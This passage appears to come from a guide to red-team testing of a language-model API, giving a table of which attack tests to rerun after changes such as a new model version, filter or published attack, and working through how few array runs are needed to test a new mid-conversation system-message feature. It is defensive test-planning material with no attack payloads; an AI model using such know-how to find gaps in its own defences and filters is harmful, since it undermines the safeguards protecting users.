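|---|---|
| New model version | The whole plan, with the attacks fitted again |
| Unexplained alarm from monitoring | The deployed profile and the worst known configuration, then the whole plan if either result moves |
| New optional feature | The most permissive profile, the feature on its own, and array runs that pair it with every other setting |
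| New default value | The deployed profile with the new value |
| New or altered filter, summary or other compulsory step | The deployed and permissive profiles and the worst known configuration, then the one-at-a-time runs |
| Higher rate limit or lower price | The worst configurations, with a larger query budget |
| Newly published attack | The deployed and permissive profiles, with the defence on and off |
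| Better judge | No new requests if the testers saved the answers |
| Feature removed | Only a check that every type of account has lost it |

A new model version requires running the whole test plan again, because a setting can keep its name but have a different effect. Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same effort level, and advises customers to repeat their tests across effort levels before reusing a setting. That advice concerns cost and quality, but the change could also affect a defence that depends on the model's reasoning.

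Testing a new feature takes far less work. Suppose the eight-component API from the staged plan adds a ninth component, the option to insert system messages partway through a conversation. The nine array runs took place without this feature, so they already pair "off" with every other setting. No component has more than three settings, so three new runs are enough to pair "on" with all of them. The first can be the run that changes only the new feature. The permissive profile takes two more runs, one with the filter on and one with it off.

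The tester should run the deployed profile again before any of these runs. That makes six runs in total, instead of more than 20. If the profile's result no longer matches the old one, something besides the new feature has changed, and the tester can't combine the old array runs with the new ones.
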